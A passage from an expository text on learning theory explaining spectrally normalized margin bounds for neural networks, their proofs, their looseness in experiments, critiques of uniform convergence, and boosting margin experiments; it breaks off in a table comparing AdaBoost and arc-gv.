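where the semicolon separates the rows. The first matrix rotates its input and stretches it by 5, so its spectral norm is 5. Its rows both have length 5, which gives a row norm of 10 and r₁ = 2. The second has spectral norm 2, row norm 3 and r₂ = 1.5. With zero reference matrices,

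Λ = (5 · 2) · ( 2^(2/3) + 1.5^(2/3) )^(3/2) = 10 · 4.93 = 49.3.

The input x = (0, 1) produces the hidden values (4, 3) and the scores (8, 3). If the first label is correct, the margin is 5 and the normalized margin is 5/49.3 = 0.101.

Now triple A₁ and double A₂. All scores grow by a factor of 6, so the margin becomes 30. The product of the spectral norms grows from 10 to 60, the ratios r₁ and r₂ stay the same, and Λ becomes 296. The normalized margin is still 0.101. For 10,000 inputs of length 1 and γ equal to this margin, Λ/(γ√n) is 0.099 before and after the change. (The constants and logarithms left out here multiply it by more than 900, so the theorem serves to compare networks rather than to certify one.)

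Reference matrices matter when a layer has a natural starting point other than zero. For example, inserting a third layer between the two, with the identity as its matrix and ReLU after it, doesn't change the network's output, because the hidden values are never negative. If the new layer's reference matrix is zero, its ratio is 2 and Λ rises from 49.3 to 95.0, but if the reference is the identity, the ratio is 0 and Λ stays at 49.3. Bartlett and colleagues suggest the identity reference for residual networks, whose layers add a learned correction to their input. The weights at initialization can also serve as references, since they do not depend on the data. The bound is then smaller for a network that stays near its starting point, especially if the weights into only a few units change.

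A nonzero reference breaks the exact invariance. If M₁ is the original A₁, then r₁ is 0, but tripling A₁ while M₁ stays fixed raises r₁ to 20/15, or about 1.33.

### Covering the layers one at a time

The proof replaces the infinite class of networks with a finite set called a cover. Every network in the class is within a distance ε of some element of the cover, measured on the training inputs. The logarithm of the cover's size takes the place of ln N in the bound for a class of N classifiers.

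For a single layer, the proof uses the same random sampling as the rounding argument for votes. Collect the inputs as the rows of a matrix X. The layer's output, before ψ, is a weighted sum of elementary pieces, each of which sends one input coordinate, scaled to length 1 and with a plus or minus sign, to one unit. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute weights for a unit with incoming weights a add up to at most ‖a‖·‖X‖. Over all units the total is at most

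T = ‖A‖_rows · ‖X‖.

The output is therefore T times a weighted average of the pieces. The average of k pieces drawn at random according to their weights, multiplied by T, has an expected squared error of at most T²/k. Some choice of k pieces must have a squared error no larger than this, so k = T²/ε² pieces are enough for accuracy ε. With at most u inputs and u units, there are at most 2u² different pieces and (2u²)^k ways to draw k of them. The logarithm of the cover's size is therefore at most (T²/ε²)·ln(2u²), up to rounding. The cover of A − M works equally well for A, because adding the fixed output of the reference matrix M shifts every candidate by the same amount.

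The next step extends the cover through the network by induction. Suppose a candidate's output after layer i − 1 is off by e. Layer i stretches this error by at most ρᵢ‖Aᵢ‖, and approximating Aᵢ to within εᵢ adds at most ρᵢεᵢ:

new error ≤ ρᵢ‖Aᵢ‖·e + ρᵢεᵢ.

An error made early passes through all the later layers, so the early layers need finer covers. The later layers receive inputs that the earlier ones have already stretched, and larger inputs also make a cover more expensive. The two effects combine so that every layer's cost contains the full product of spectral norms. If layer i may contribute a share αᵢ of the final error ε, the logarithm of its cover size is at most

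( ‖X‖² · Πⱼ ρⱼ²‖Aⱼ‖² / ε² ) · ( rᵢ² / αᵢ² ) · ln(2u²).

The sizes of the covers multiply, so their logarithms add. It remains to choose shares αᵢ that add up to 1 and minimize the sum of rᵢ²/αᵢ². The best choice makes αᵢ proportional to rᵢ^(2/3), and the minimum is (Σ rᵢ^(2/3))³. Its square root is the correction factor in Λ, which explains the exponents 2/3 and 3/2. Equal shares would give a factor of L·√(Σ rᵢ²), which is never smaller.

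The margin enters the bound when the ramp loss is applied to the network's scores. Because of the loss's slope, a cover of the scores at distance ε gives a cover of the losses at distance 2ε/γ. The logarithm of the cover size for the losses at distance ε is then C²/ε², where C = (2/γ)·‖X‖·Λ·√ln(2u²).

A cover at one distance would give a poor rate. Its candidates contribute about C/(ε√n) to the Rademacher complexity and the approximation error contributes ε/√n, and since C grows as √n, the best ε leaves a total of order n^(−1/4). Dudley's entropy integral combines covers at many distances, each half the one before. Moving from one cover to the next changes the losses by only about ε, which cancels the 1/ε in the square root of the logarithm. Each level therefore adds about C/n, and about ln n levels are needed:

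R(ramp losses) ≤ 4/n^(3/2) + 18·C·ln n / n.

Inserting this into the ramp-loss bound completes the proof when the norms and γ are fixed in advance. To cover the norms of a trained network, Bartlett and colleagues divide the possible values of γ, ‖X‖, ‖Aᵢ‖ and ‖Aᵢ − Mᵢ‖_rows into a grid and give each cell a share of δ. This doubles the leading constant and replaces each norm with a slightly larger value.

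### The lower bound

Some dependence on the product of spectral norms is unavoidable for the complexity of the scores. A ReLU network can compute any linear function ⟨a, x⟩. Its first layer passes ⟨a, x⟩ to one unit and −⟨a, x⟩ to another, the middle layers copy both values, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first. The spectral norms are √2·‖a‖, then 1 for each middle layer, then √2, so their product is 2‖a‖. Networks whose product is at most s therefore include all linear functions with ‖a‖ ≤ s/2, and their Rademacher complexity is at least

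c · s · ‖X‖ / n

for some constant c. (The printed theorem omits the factor 1/n, which the paper's own definition of complexity requires.)

This matches the product in Λ but not the correction factor, which can be as large as L^(3/2)·u. Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge the gap. The networks in the construction compute only linear functions, so the example doesn't show that depth or width makes learning harder. Nong and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, argue that lower bounds of this kind reflect the scale of the output more than the complexity of the class. They also point out that these bounds do not address networks whose spectral norms are of order 1, or bounded losses. The ramp loss is bounded, so a better bound on the error may still be possible.

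### Noise in the weights

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, prove a similar bound without covers. They add Gaussian noise to every weight, as in the PAC-Bayes argument for linear classifiers, and work out how much noise they can add before the outputs change by more than the margins allow.

Suppose that, with probability at least 1/2, the noise changes every score by less than γ/4 on every allowed input. When this happens, the difference between any two scores changes by less than γ/2. If the original network misclassifies an input, the noisy one therefore has a margin below γ/2 on it, and if the noisy network has a margin below γ/2 on a training example, the original has a margin below γ. As in the linear case, the penalty depends on a relative entropy, which for noise of standard deviation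 s is the sum of all squared weights divided by 2s².

So the noise should be as large as the margins permit. If noise matrices Uᵢ satisfy ‖Uᵢ‖ ≤ ‖Aᵢ‖/L and the inputs have length at most B, the output of a ReLU network changes by at most

e · B · Πⱼ‖Aⱼ‖ · Σᵢ ‖Uᵢ‖/‖Aᵢ‖,

where e ≈ 2.72 comes from (1 + 1/L)^L. The proof is another induction over layers. Rescaling can give all layers the same spectral norm β without changing the network's function. Gaussian noise on a u × u matrix has a spectral norm of about s√u, up to a logarithm, so s can be about γ/(L·B·β^(L−1)·√u). Substituting this into the relative entropy gives a bound of the same form as before, with Λ replaced by

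Λ′ = Πᵢ‖Aᵢ‖ · L · √( Σᵢ u·‖Aᵢ‖_F² / ‖Aᵢ‖² ).

This never improves on the 2017 bound, ignoring logarithms. A matrix with u rows satisfies ‖A‖_rows ≤ √u·‖A‖_F, again by Cauchy–Schwarz, and L·√(Σ rᵢ²) is what the covering proof gives with equal shares. Both steps can only increase the result, so Λ ≤ Λ′. Λ and Λ′ are equal when all units in a layer have incoming weight vectors of the same length and all layers have the same ratio. In the two-by-two example, Λ is 49.3 and Λ′ is 51.0.

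The comparison was less clear at first, because the first preprint by Bartlett and colleagues used the sum of the absolute values of all weights instead of the row norm. For 100 × 100 matrices, the three measures are:

| Matrix | Sum of absolute values | √100 × Frobenius norm | Row norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries +1 or −1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One row of +1 or −1, rest zero | 100 | 100 | 10 |
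| A single 1, rest zero | 1 | 10 | 1 |

The PAC-Bayes bound was better than the preprint's for dense matrices but worse for very sparse ones. The row norm is never larger than either measure, and Neyshabur and colleagues concede that the revised bound is strictly better than theirs. However, their proof is shorter and easier to adapt to other noise distributions. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the spectrally normalized bounds as differing only in the norm ball that constrains the weights.

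### The 2017 experiments

Bartlett and colleagues tested whether normalized margins vary with the difficulty of a learning problem. They trained AlexNet using plain stochastic gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 and no weight decay, batch normalization or other regularization. They used the same settings throughout. They divided each training example's margin by Λ‖X‖/n, the quantity in the theorem with the logarithms omitted, and plotted the distribution. A distribution farther to the right means a smaller bound. The plots used the preprint's version of Λ, and using other norms in the correction factor made a negligible difference.

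On CIFAR-10, the normalized margin distribution for random labels lay clearly to the left of the one for true labels, although the raw margins had not separated the two networks. The distribution for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which many methods reach about 1% test error, lay far to the right of the one for CIFAR-10. With random labels, the MNIST distribution lay to the left of both CIFAR-10 distributions, but only slightly to the left of the one for random labels. CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, looked about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels. Bartlett and colleagues considered this consistent with the high test error of their untuned network on CIFAR-100.

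They also followed the networks through training. At first, the product of spectral norms rose and fell with the generalization gap. The product grew later in training, but dividing it by the margins gave a declining curve. The normalized margin distributions converged even though the weights did not.

Low-margin inputs were also more sensitive to noise. When Bartlett and colleagues added uniform noise at a scale of 0.15, the label changed on 5.86% of the images among the 100 lowest-margin CIFAR-10 inputs, compared with 0.04% among high-margin inputs.

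These results made spectral complexity a common starting point for later work, including regressions that predict test error from margins. The evidence is limited, however, because it comes from one architecture and one optimizer and compares plotted curves for a few problems of very different difficulty. It does not show that normalized margins can rank networks trained on the same data. The theorem also takes the trained network as given, and the paper leaves open why stochastic gradient descent should find large normalized margins.

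Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, produced no visible shift in the normalized margins at any strength tried. Huang and Li later varied the weight decay in wide two-layer networks trained on modular addition. Normalized margins and test accuracy rose together up to a moderate strength, beyond which both training and test accuracy fell. Their task, optimizer and normalization all differ from those of the 2017 work, so the two results do not contradict each other.

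In their analysis, the right divisor for the margin depends heavily on the architecture. For ReLU networks, they divide by the spectral norm of the second layer times the Frobenius norm of the first. For networks with sine units, they divide only by the largest sum of absolute second-layer weights for any one score. The size of the first-layer weights does not matter here because the inputs are whole-number counts, so adding 2π to one of these weights leaves the output unchanged. If the smallest normalized margin stays above a positive constant, the true error of the sine network for addition modulo p is at most of order p/√n, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of width.

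### Convolutional networks and structured weights

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at many positions. Lin and Zhang (2019), in *Generalization Bounds for Convolutional Neural Networks*, write such a layer as an ordinary weight matrix, which lets them keep the ramp loss and the layer-by-layer covers. For example, a 2 × 2 filter on a 3 × 4 image has six positions, so its matrix is 6 × 12. Only 24 of the 72 entries are nonzero, and these take only four different values. The row norm does not account for this repetition and counts the filter's length six times. Lin and Zhang instead bound the complexity using the filter weights, which gives a tighter bound under certain conditions.

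Fully connected layers can also have structure, and norm-based bounds improve on counting weights only when they do. In the most favourable case, the product of spectral norms is no larger than the margin and the inputs have length 1. The square of the complexity term is then about L³r²/n, compared with L²u²/n for a bound based on the VC dimension. A u × u matrix of independent Gaussian weights has r ≈ u/2, so for such matrices the norm-based bound is no better with four or more layers.

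Recent bounds combine the two approaches within each matrix. Ledent and colleagues choose an exponent p between 0 and 2 and add up the p-th powers of the matrix's singular values, which are its stretch factors along perpendicular directions. The sum is the rank at p = 0 and the squared Frobenius norm at p = 2. For a 100 × 100 matrix with singular values 1, 0.5 and 98 copies of 0.01, the rank is 100, but the sum is 11.5 at p = 0.5 and 2.5 at p = 1. With intermediate exponents, the sum thus acts as a soft version of the rank that gives little weight to tiny singular values.

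The proof splits the matrix into two parts by whether its singular values exceed a threshold t. If the sum of their p-th powers is S, at most S/t^p of them exceed t. The part with these large singular values therefore has low rank, and counting its parameters gives a small cover. The other part has a squared Frobenius norm of at most t²·u, so the proof uses a norm-based cover for it. Lowering t makes the first cover larger and the second smaller, and the best t balances them. The remaining steps are the same as in the 2017 proof.

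If all layers use the same p, both 1/γ and the product of spectral norms enter the resulting bound with the power p/(p + 2) instead of 1. Halving γ doubles the complexity term of the 2017 bound, but it multiplies this one by 1.41 at p = 2 and by 1.26 at p = 1, and leaves it unchanged at p = 0. The drawback is that the bound depends explicitly on the width u. At p = 0, the number of examples needed is of order L²·u·rank, up to logarithms, compared with L²·u² for counting all the weights. For layers of width 1,000 and rank 10, this is 100 times smaller. The margin then affects the bound only through logarithms, so the bound is based on the number of effective parameters. The theorem holds for all p at once, so one can choose the best p for each layer after training.

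Nong and Ledent apply the same idea to individual weights instead of singular values. They count the few large weights and measure the many small ones, with p at most 1. As p approaches 0, the generalization bound depends on the number of nonzero weights. Neither version is always better. A 1,000 × 1,000 diagonal matrix of full rank has only 1,000 nonzero weights, but the rank-based bound counts a million parameters. A dense matrix of the same size with rank 1 has a million nonzero weights, but the rank-based bound counts only 1,000 parameters, up to constants.

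Both papers also replace part of the product of spectral norms with measured quantities. An error at layer i still passes through the later layers, but the size of the input to layer i can be measured on the training set and is usually much smaller than the product of the earlier norms. In experiments by Nong and Ledent on CIFAR-10, optimizing over p gave larger exponents after this change, so the bounds depended more on norms and less on counting weights. The networks had three convolutional and five fully connected layers and were trained with a penalty that favours sparse weights. With logarithmic factors left out, both the sparse and the rank-based bounds were much smaller than a bound that counts every weight.

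### Transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, add attention layers, in which each position of the input takes a weighted average over the others. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) extends the singular-value method to simplified transformers with one attention head per layer. Its theorem covers networks with a single output and any bounded Lipschitz loss. The two-class ramp loss is bounded and Lipschitz, so the theorem includes a margin bound, although the theorem's simplified form treats the slope 1/γ as a constant.

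Earlier norm-based transformer bounds contain a factor C^L, where C limits how much one layer can amplify an error. With C = 2 and L = 12 layers, this factor is 4,096. In the new bound, the exponent is again multiplied by p/(p + 2), which reduces the factor to 16 at p = 1 and to 1 at p = 0. However, the new bound depends explicitly on the hidden dimension, the number of coordinates that represent each position. The earlier bounds depend explicitly on the hidden dimension only through logarithms, but the norms they use typically also grow with it.

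Sakai and Imaizumi compared the leading factor in their bound with the one in a 2022 bound by Edelman and colleagues, using trained BERT models of different sizes. Sakai and Imaizumi's factor grew more slowly with depth and hidden dimension. The comparison leaves out the constants and logarithms that a complete bound would include.

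## How loose are the deep-network bounds, and what would tighten them?

A margin bound computed for a trained deep network is usually above 1, so it is vacuous. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) evaluated a margin bound with explicit constants, published by Tomer Galanti and colleagues in 2023. The bound was about 3.1 million for a convolutional network on MNIST with a test error of 0.5%, and 3.8 × 10¹⁹ for a ResNet18 (an 18-layer residual network) on CIFAR-10 with a test error of 5.8%. With the weights held fixed, this bound shrinks as 1/√n, so bringing the MNIST value below 1 would take about ten trillion times as much data.

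The bounds are tighter for shallow networks, but still too loose to be useful. In *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018) trained two-layer ReLU networks with up to 32,768 hidden units on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They computed several bounds, including all constants, with γ set to the 5th percentile of the training margins. They wrote each penalty as √(C/n), where C is the effective capacity. For the norm-based bounds, C was much larger than n, so the penalties exceeded 1.

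### Where the excess comes from

Most of the excess comes from multiplying worst cases across layers. Consider a network that applies the matrices

A₁ = [10 0; 0 0.1], A₂ = [0.1 0; 0 10]

with a ReLU in between. Both spectral norms are 10, so their product is 100. But the second matrix shrinks the coordinate that the first one stretches, and the network returns every non-negative input unchanged. Its Lipschitz constant is 1. With five such pairs in a row, the product is 10¹⁰ and the Lipschitz constant is still 1.

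Even without such cancellation, a layer stretches a typical input much less than the worst-case input. A large square matrix of independent Gaussian weights, scaled to preserve the length of a typical vector, has a spectral norm of about 2. The ReLU that follows removes about half of the squared length, which divides the length by about √2. Each layer therefore multiplies the overestimate by about 2√2, or about 134 million over 18 layers.

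The bound that Bazinet and colleagues computed also contains a product over layers, in which each layer contributes the square root of the number of inputs to a unit. For a 3 × 3 filter this square root is 3, so sixteen such layers contribute a factor of 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, not counting the weight norms.

A cleverer proof for the same class of networks would not remove all of this. The lower bound of Bartlett and colleagues used networks that compute linear functions, and it left open whether width really adds complexity. Neyshabur and colleagues settled this for two-layer ReLU networks with h hidden units and spectral norms of at most s₁ and s₂. On some inputs, the Rademacher complexity of this class is at least

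c · s₁s₂ · √h · ‖X‖ / n,

which is √h times the earlier lower bound. A substantially smaller bound therefore needs either a smaller class of networks or some property of the actual data.

One attempt to tighten the bounds used a smaller class of networks. For each hidden unit j, let βⱼ be the distance that training moved its incoming weights, and αⱼ the length of its outgoing weight vector. The main part of the complexity term is proportional to Σ αⱼβⱼ. In the experiments, αⱼ and βⱼ both shrank faster than 1/√h as the number of hidden units h grew. The earlier norm-based bounds eventually rose with width. The new bound was the only one that kept falling, as the test error did, but it was still vacuous.

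### Bounds that grow with the training set

A bound can be far too large and still be informative if it rises and falls with the test error. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked whether the bounds fall when the training set grows. They trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST, updating the weights after each example. They stopped training when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10, and set γ = 10 in the bounds.

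The product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to n, which outweighed the 1/√n factor in the bounds. Both the 2017 spectral bound and its PAC-Bayes counterpart grew roughly as n^0.68, while the test error fell as n^(−0.43). With 16 times as much data, the test error fell by about 70% and the bounds grew more than sixfold.

The result depends on how one trains:

| Setting | Bounds change as | Test error changes as |
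|---|---|---|
| Depth 5, one example per update | n^0.68 | n^(−0.43) |
| 32 examples per update | n^(−0.23) | n^(−0.44) |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | n^(−0.066) | n^(−0.35) |

These bounds sometimes fall as the data grows, but only at about half the rate of the test error or less. A larger threshold did not help much either. With γ at the median training margin, the bounds still grew as n^0.48, and the margin error alone was 0.5. At a fixed n of 16,384, reducing the batch size raised the bounds about a hundredfold, although the test error fell slightly.

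One possible cause of the looseness is specific to margins. A network could raise its scores in tiny regions around the training inputs without moving its decision boundary. The average training margin would then exceed the average test margin by some amount Δ. A bound that relies on the contraction step also limits this difference divided by γ, so it could not fall below Δ/γ. Nagarajan and Kolter measured the difference on MNIST. It fell as n^(−0.33) and was well below γ for large n, so it explains at most a small part of the looseness. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), Nagarajan's thesis, reports the same conclusion and attributes the looseness to a more basic weakness.

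### A classifier that uniform convergence cannot certify

That weakness concerns uniform convergence, the standard method of bounding a whole class of classifiers at once. Researchers usually tighten such a bound by shrinking the class, but Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a problem in which even the smallest useful class gives a vacuous bound.

Labels are +1 or −1 with equal probability, and every input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise consists of D independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32. The learning algorithm starts with zero weights and adds y·x for each training example. The resulting linear classifier has these margins:

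- The signal weights are 2nu, which contribute 2n · 2/n = 4 to every margin.
- On a training example, the noise weights contribute about 32, because they contain that example's own noise. The margin is about 36.
- On a fresh example, the noise weights contribute a random amount with standard deviation 32√(n/D). For D = 1,000n this is about 1, so the margin is about 4 ± 1 and the true error is about 0.004%.

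Reversing the sign of the noise in every training input gives a sample that is as likely as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric. But the classifier's margins on it are about 4 − 32 = −28, so it gets every example wrong.

A uniform bound may fail on a fraction δ of all possible samples, but these must be the same samples for every classifier. If δ is below 1/4, there is always some sample S for which the bound has to hold on both S and its reversed version, while the classifier trained on S has a tiny true error but misclassifies the whole reversed version. This classifier's true error and its error on the reversed version differ by nearly 1, so the bound must be nearly 1. This holds even if the class contains only classifiers that the algorithm produces and that have tiny true error.

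The theorem covers the ramp loss, and the standard margin bound for linear classifiers fails here. The weight vector has length 6√n, the inputs have length about 5.7, and the training margins are about 36. The complexity term is therefore about 2 · 6√n · 5.7 / (36√n) = 1.9 for every n.

Nagarajan and Kolter found similar behaviour in a trained network. They drew inputs from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1 and one class on each, and trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. The test error fell as n^(−0.5). They then moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of the moved points, even when there were about 60,000.

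### Replies

The gap in these examples is harmless because the reversed sample overstates the classifier's error, and a guarantee only has to rule out classifiers whose error is understated. The argument would therefore not apply to a truly one-sided bound. The ramp-loss proof begins with a one-sided quantity but then bounds it using Rademacher complexity, which stays the same when every random sign flips, so the penalty covers both directions. Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds have the same problem, and they know of no easy way to make any of these tools one-sided. They also leave open whether uniform convergence might work for networks trained with explicit regularization such as weight decay.

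Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, keep the two-sided tool but apply it to a different classifier. Let h be the trained classifier and g a surrogate that depends less closely on the training data. Then, on average over samples,

true error of h − training error of h
= (true error of h − true error of g)
+ (true error of g − training error of g)
+ (training error of g − training error of h).

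Uniform convergence is needed only for the middle line, and other arguments can handle the rest. In the linear example, g could be the classifier with the noise weights set to zero. This classifier has very few parameters, so its bound is small, and a direct calculation with fresh Gaussian noise shows how little true error the noise weights add.

Their own example classifies strings of bits by whether ones are in the majority. The trained classifier is correct on every input except the opposites of its training strings, which have every bit flipped. With 1,000 training strings of 100 bits, it errs on at most 1,000 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. But the opposites are as likely to be drawn as a sample as the original strings, and the classifier gets essentially all of them wrong, so a uniform bound is again nearly 1. The surrogate replaces the first 20 bits of each training string with random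 bits and averages over the results. Its true error is the same on average, but its error on the opposites falls from 1 to about one in a million. Uniform convergence now works for the surrogates, and the theorem limits the expected gap for the original classifier to 0.014.

Negrea and colleagues treat linear regression with more features than examples in the same way, using a surrogate trained on labels without noise. So the failure comes from applying uniform convergence to a class that contains the trained classifier itself, and Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem about such classes still holds. The reply does not address the growth of the bounds on MNIST. It also depends on knowing which information to leave out of the surrogate, which is easy in a constructed problem but unclear for a deep network trained on photographs.

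### Measuring sensitivity on the data

Other work keeps the margin and replaces the product of spectral norms. Wei and Ma (2019), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, define an all-layer margin, which measures how much one must disturb the layers, all at the same time, to change a correct prediction. Let the network apply the functions f₁, …, f_L in turn, and add a disturbance vᵢ after each layer:

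h₁ = f₁(x) + v₁·‖x‖, hᵢ = fᵢ(hᵢ₋₁) + vᵢ·‖hᵢ₋₁‖.

The all-layer margin M is the smallest value of √(Σ‖vᵢ‖²) that makes the prediction wrong. It is zero if the prediction is already wrong. For networks with no training errors, with probability at least 1 − δ,

**true error ≤ c · (C₁ + … + C_L) · √( average of 1/M² ) · ln² n / √n + c · ln(n/δ) / n,**

where Cᵢ measures the complexity of layer i through the size of its covers.

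The complexities add instead of multiplying because of how M is defined. Suppose we replace each layer with an element of a cover whose output on any h differs by at most εᵢ‖h‖. This change has the form of a permitted disturbance, so it alters M by at most √(Σεᵢ²), however strongly later layers amplify it. Amplification still makes M smaller, but only if it occurs near the training examples. The bound also uses an average over examples rather than the smallest margin. If 99 of 100 examples have M = 1 and one has M = 0.1, the square root in the bound is 1.4, while a bound based on the smallest margin would have 10 in its place.

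Finding M exactly requires solving a hard optimisation problem for every example, though Wei and Ma derive a lower bound on it from the output margin, the sizes of the hidden layers and the network's derivatives. The theorem does not give a usable number, because the constant c is unspecified and ln² n is 117 for 50,000 examples. It also does not help with Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, because with a single layer M is the output margin divided by the length of the input, and the leading term again fails to shrink as n grows. The all-layer margin's practical use has been in training, where a method that increases it improved the test performance of wide residual networks on the CIFAR datasets.

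Another replacement uses optimal transport, which matches the points of one sample with those of another so that the average distance between matched points is as small as possible. For the samples {0, 2} and {1, 2} on a line, the best matching pairs 0 with 1 and 2 with 2, at an average distance of 0.5. *Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport* (Chuang et al., 2021) replaces Rademacher complexity with the k-variance, which is the expected value of this minimum distance for two independent random subsets of the data, each of size k.

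The ramp-loss proof, which compares the training sample with a second, ghost sample, shows why this works. Match each training example with a ghost example of the same class, and let t be the distance between their features, that is, their representations at some hidden layer. If the margin is Λ-Lipschitz in the features (Λ here is a plain Lipschitz constant), the two ramp losses differ by at most Λt/γ. Ignoring differences in class sizes between the samples, and writing V for the expected matching cost, we get

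true error ≤ empirical ramp risk + (Λ/γ)·V + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

Λ depends only on the layers after the chosen one. For features from the last hidden layer, Λ involves a single matrix instead of a product over the whole network, and V is small when each class forms a tight cluster. But this simple argument requires features fixed before seeing the sample, and training learns them from the sample. V can also shrink slowly as the sample grows. If the features vary in ten dimensions, halving V takes about 1,000 times as much data.

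Chuang and colleagues report that margins normalized by the k-variance are easy to estimate. These margins correlated well with the generalization error of the networks in the Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning competition, where entrants had to predict that error from the weights and the training data. This does not imply that the bound itself is below 1.

In 2023, Munn and colleagues proposed a third normalizer, the geometric complexity. It is the squared length of the gradient of the network's scores with respect to the input, averaged over the training inputs. Their bound grows with this quantity relative to the margin. For a linear classifier, the square root of the geometric complexity is ‖w‖, as in the classical bound. For a network with slope 1 near 99% of the examples and slope 50 near the rest, the square root is 5.1, while the Lipschitz constant is at least 50. Because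 the network may be steep away from the training inputs, a guarantee also needs an assumption about the data distribution, such as that a function with small gradients on average cannot vary much over typical inputs.

### Bounds below 1 without margins

Bounds that ignore margins can be far smaller. Early examples applied only to altered networks, such as ones with random noise in their weights or heavily compressed ones. Bazinet and colleagues transfer such guarantees to the original network f through a surrogate h. Whenever f is wrong and h is right, their predictions differ, so

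true error of f ≤ true error of h + probability that f and h disagree.

Estimating the disagreement requires fresh inputs but no labels. The table lists the resulting limits at 99% confidence, alongside the margin bound and a 2025 bound by Than and Phan based on dividing the input space into cells.

| | Convolutional network, MNIST | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | 0.50% | 5.84% |
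| Margin bound | 3.1 × 10⁸ % | 3.8 × 10²¹ % |
| Partition of the input space | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Surrogate: random subset | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Surrogate: PAC-Bayes | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Surrogate: compressed model | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Surrogate: Pick-To-Learn | 3.9% | 57.1% |

The partition bound is barely useful, since guessing at random among ten classes gives an error of 90%. All four surrogate bounds are well below that. The best one uses the simplest surrogate, a second network trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest. This bound includes no measure of complexity. Much of the success of the compressed and PAC-Bayes surrogates also comes from data that their bounds do not cover. On CIFAR-10, Bazinet and colleagues first trained these surrogates on half or more of the training set, then applied the bound only to the small changes made with the rest. For the compressed model,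 the best bound came from changes that took about 30 bytes to describe and hardly improved accuracy.

These numbers are therefore useful certificates, but they do little to explain why the original network generalizes. A labelled test set would give a better certificate. If the ResNet18 had the same 5.84% error rate on 10,000 fresh images, that result would bound its true error at about 6.4%.

Disagreement bounds also loosen when a small surrogate cannot closely approximate the network. Bazinet and colleagues applied the method to DistilBERT and GPT-2, two language models they had trained to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews. On a loss with a maximum of 0.18, DistilBERT had a test loss of 0.012 and a bound of 0.059. GPT-2 had a slightly lower test loss, 0.010, but its bound was 0.152.

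## Does a larger margin always mean fewer test errors?

A bound that is too loose to guarantee a low error rate could still rank classifiers correctly. If it does, then of two classifiers built from equally complex parts, the one with larger training margins should make fewer test errors. Researchers first tested this idea on boosting, and the classifier with larger margins made more test errors.

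### AdaBoost and arc-gv

AdaBoost weights each new base classifier by its edge r, which is the weighted share of training examples it gets right minus the share it gets wrong. The classifier's weight in the vote is

½ ln( (1 + r) / (1 − r) ).

A decision tree that correctly classifies 75% of the training examples by weight has an edge of 0.5 and a vote weight of 0.55. If A is the sum of the vote weights so far, a training example with margin m has a weight proportional to e^(−A·m). With A = 20, an example with margin 0.1 has about 3,000 times the weight of one with margin 0.5, even though the vote classifies both correctly.

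So AdaBoost keeps focusing on examples it classifies correctly by only a small margin, even after it makes no training errors. Schapire and colleagues used this to explain why the test error on their letter data kept falling after the training error had reached zero. The test error ended at 3.1%, compared with 13.8% for a single tree and 6.6% for an unweighted vote of 1,000 trees trained on random resamples.

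Breiman described boosting as a game in which one player picks training examples and the other picks a weighted vote. By the minimax theorem, the largest minimum margin that any vote can reach equals the smallest edge to which a weighting of the examples can limit the best base classifier. Breiman's algorithm, arc-gv, finds such a vote. It differs from AdaBoost only in subtracting

½ ln( (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ) )

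from each vote weight, where ρ is the current minimum margin. At ρ = 0.3, the tree with an edge of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.24 instead of 0.55.

Breiman ran AdaBoost and arc-gv for 100 rounds with decision trees of a fixed size. With 16 leaves per tree, arc-gv produced larger margins across the whole distribution but had higher test error on almost every dataset. Breiman's own bound on test error depends on the minimum margin, so it would have been lower for arc-gv. In a passage that Zhu, Huang and Yao quote, Breiman warned of overfitting "if we try too hard to make the margins larger".

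### Deeper trees

Reyzin and Schapire repeated the experiment in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity* (2006). At 100 rounds they did not find clearly larger margins for arc-gv, so they ran 500 rounds. The table gives their averages over ten random splits of each dataset. The depth of a tree is the largest number of tests between its root and a leaf.

| Dataset | Test error, AdaBoost | Test error, arc-gv | Minimum margin, AdaBoost | Minimum margin, arc-gv | Depth, AdaBoost | Depth, arc-gv |
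|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 3.04% | 0.61 | 0.64 | 7.86 | 9.71 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 3.46% | 7.69% | 0.77 | 0.97 | 7.23 | 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96% | 1.76% | 0.88 | 0.95 | 7.41 | 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04% | 2.38% | 0.49 | 0.53 | 6.70 | 7.39 |
| Splice (DNA) | 3.18% | 3.45% | 0.42 | 0.46 | 6.67 | 7.12 |

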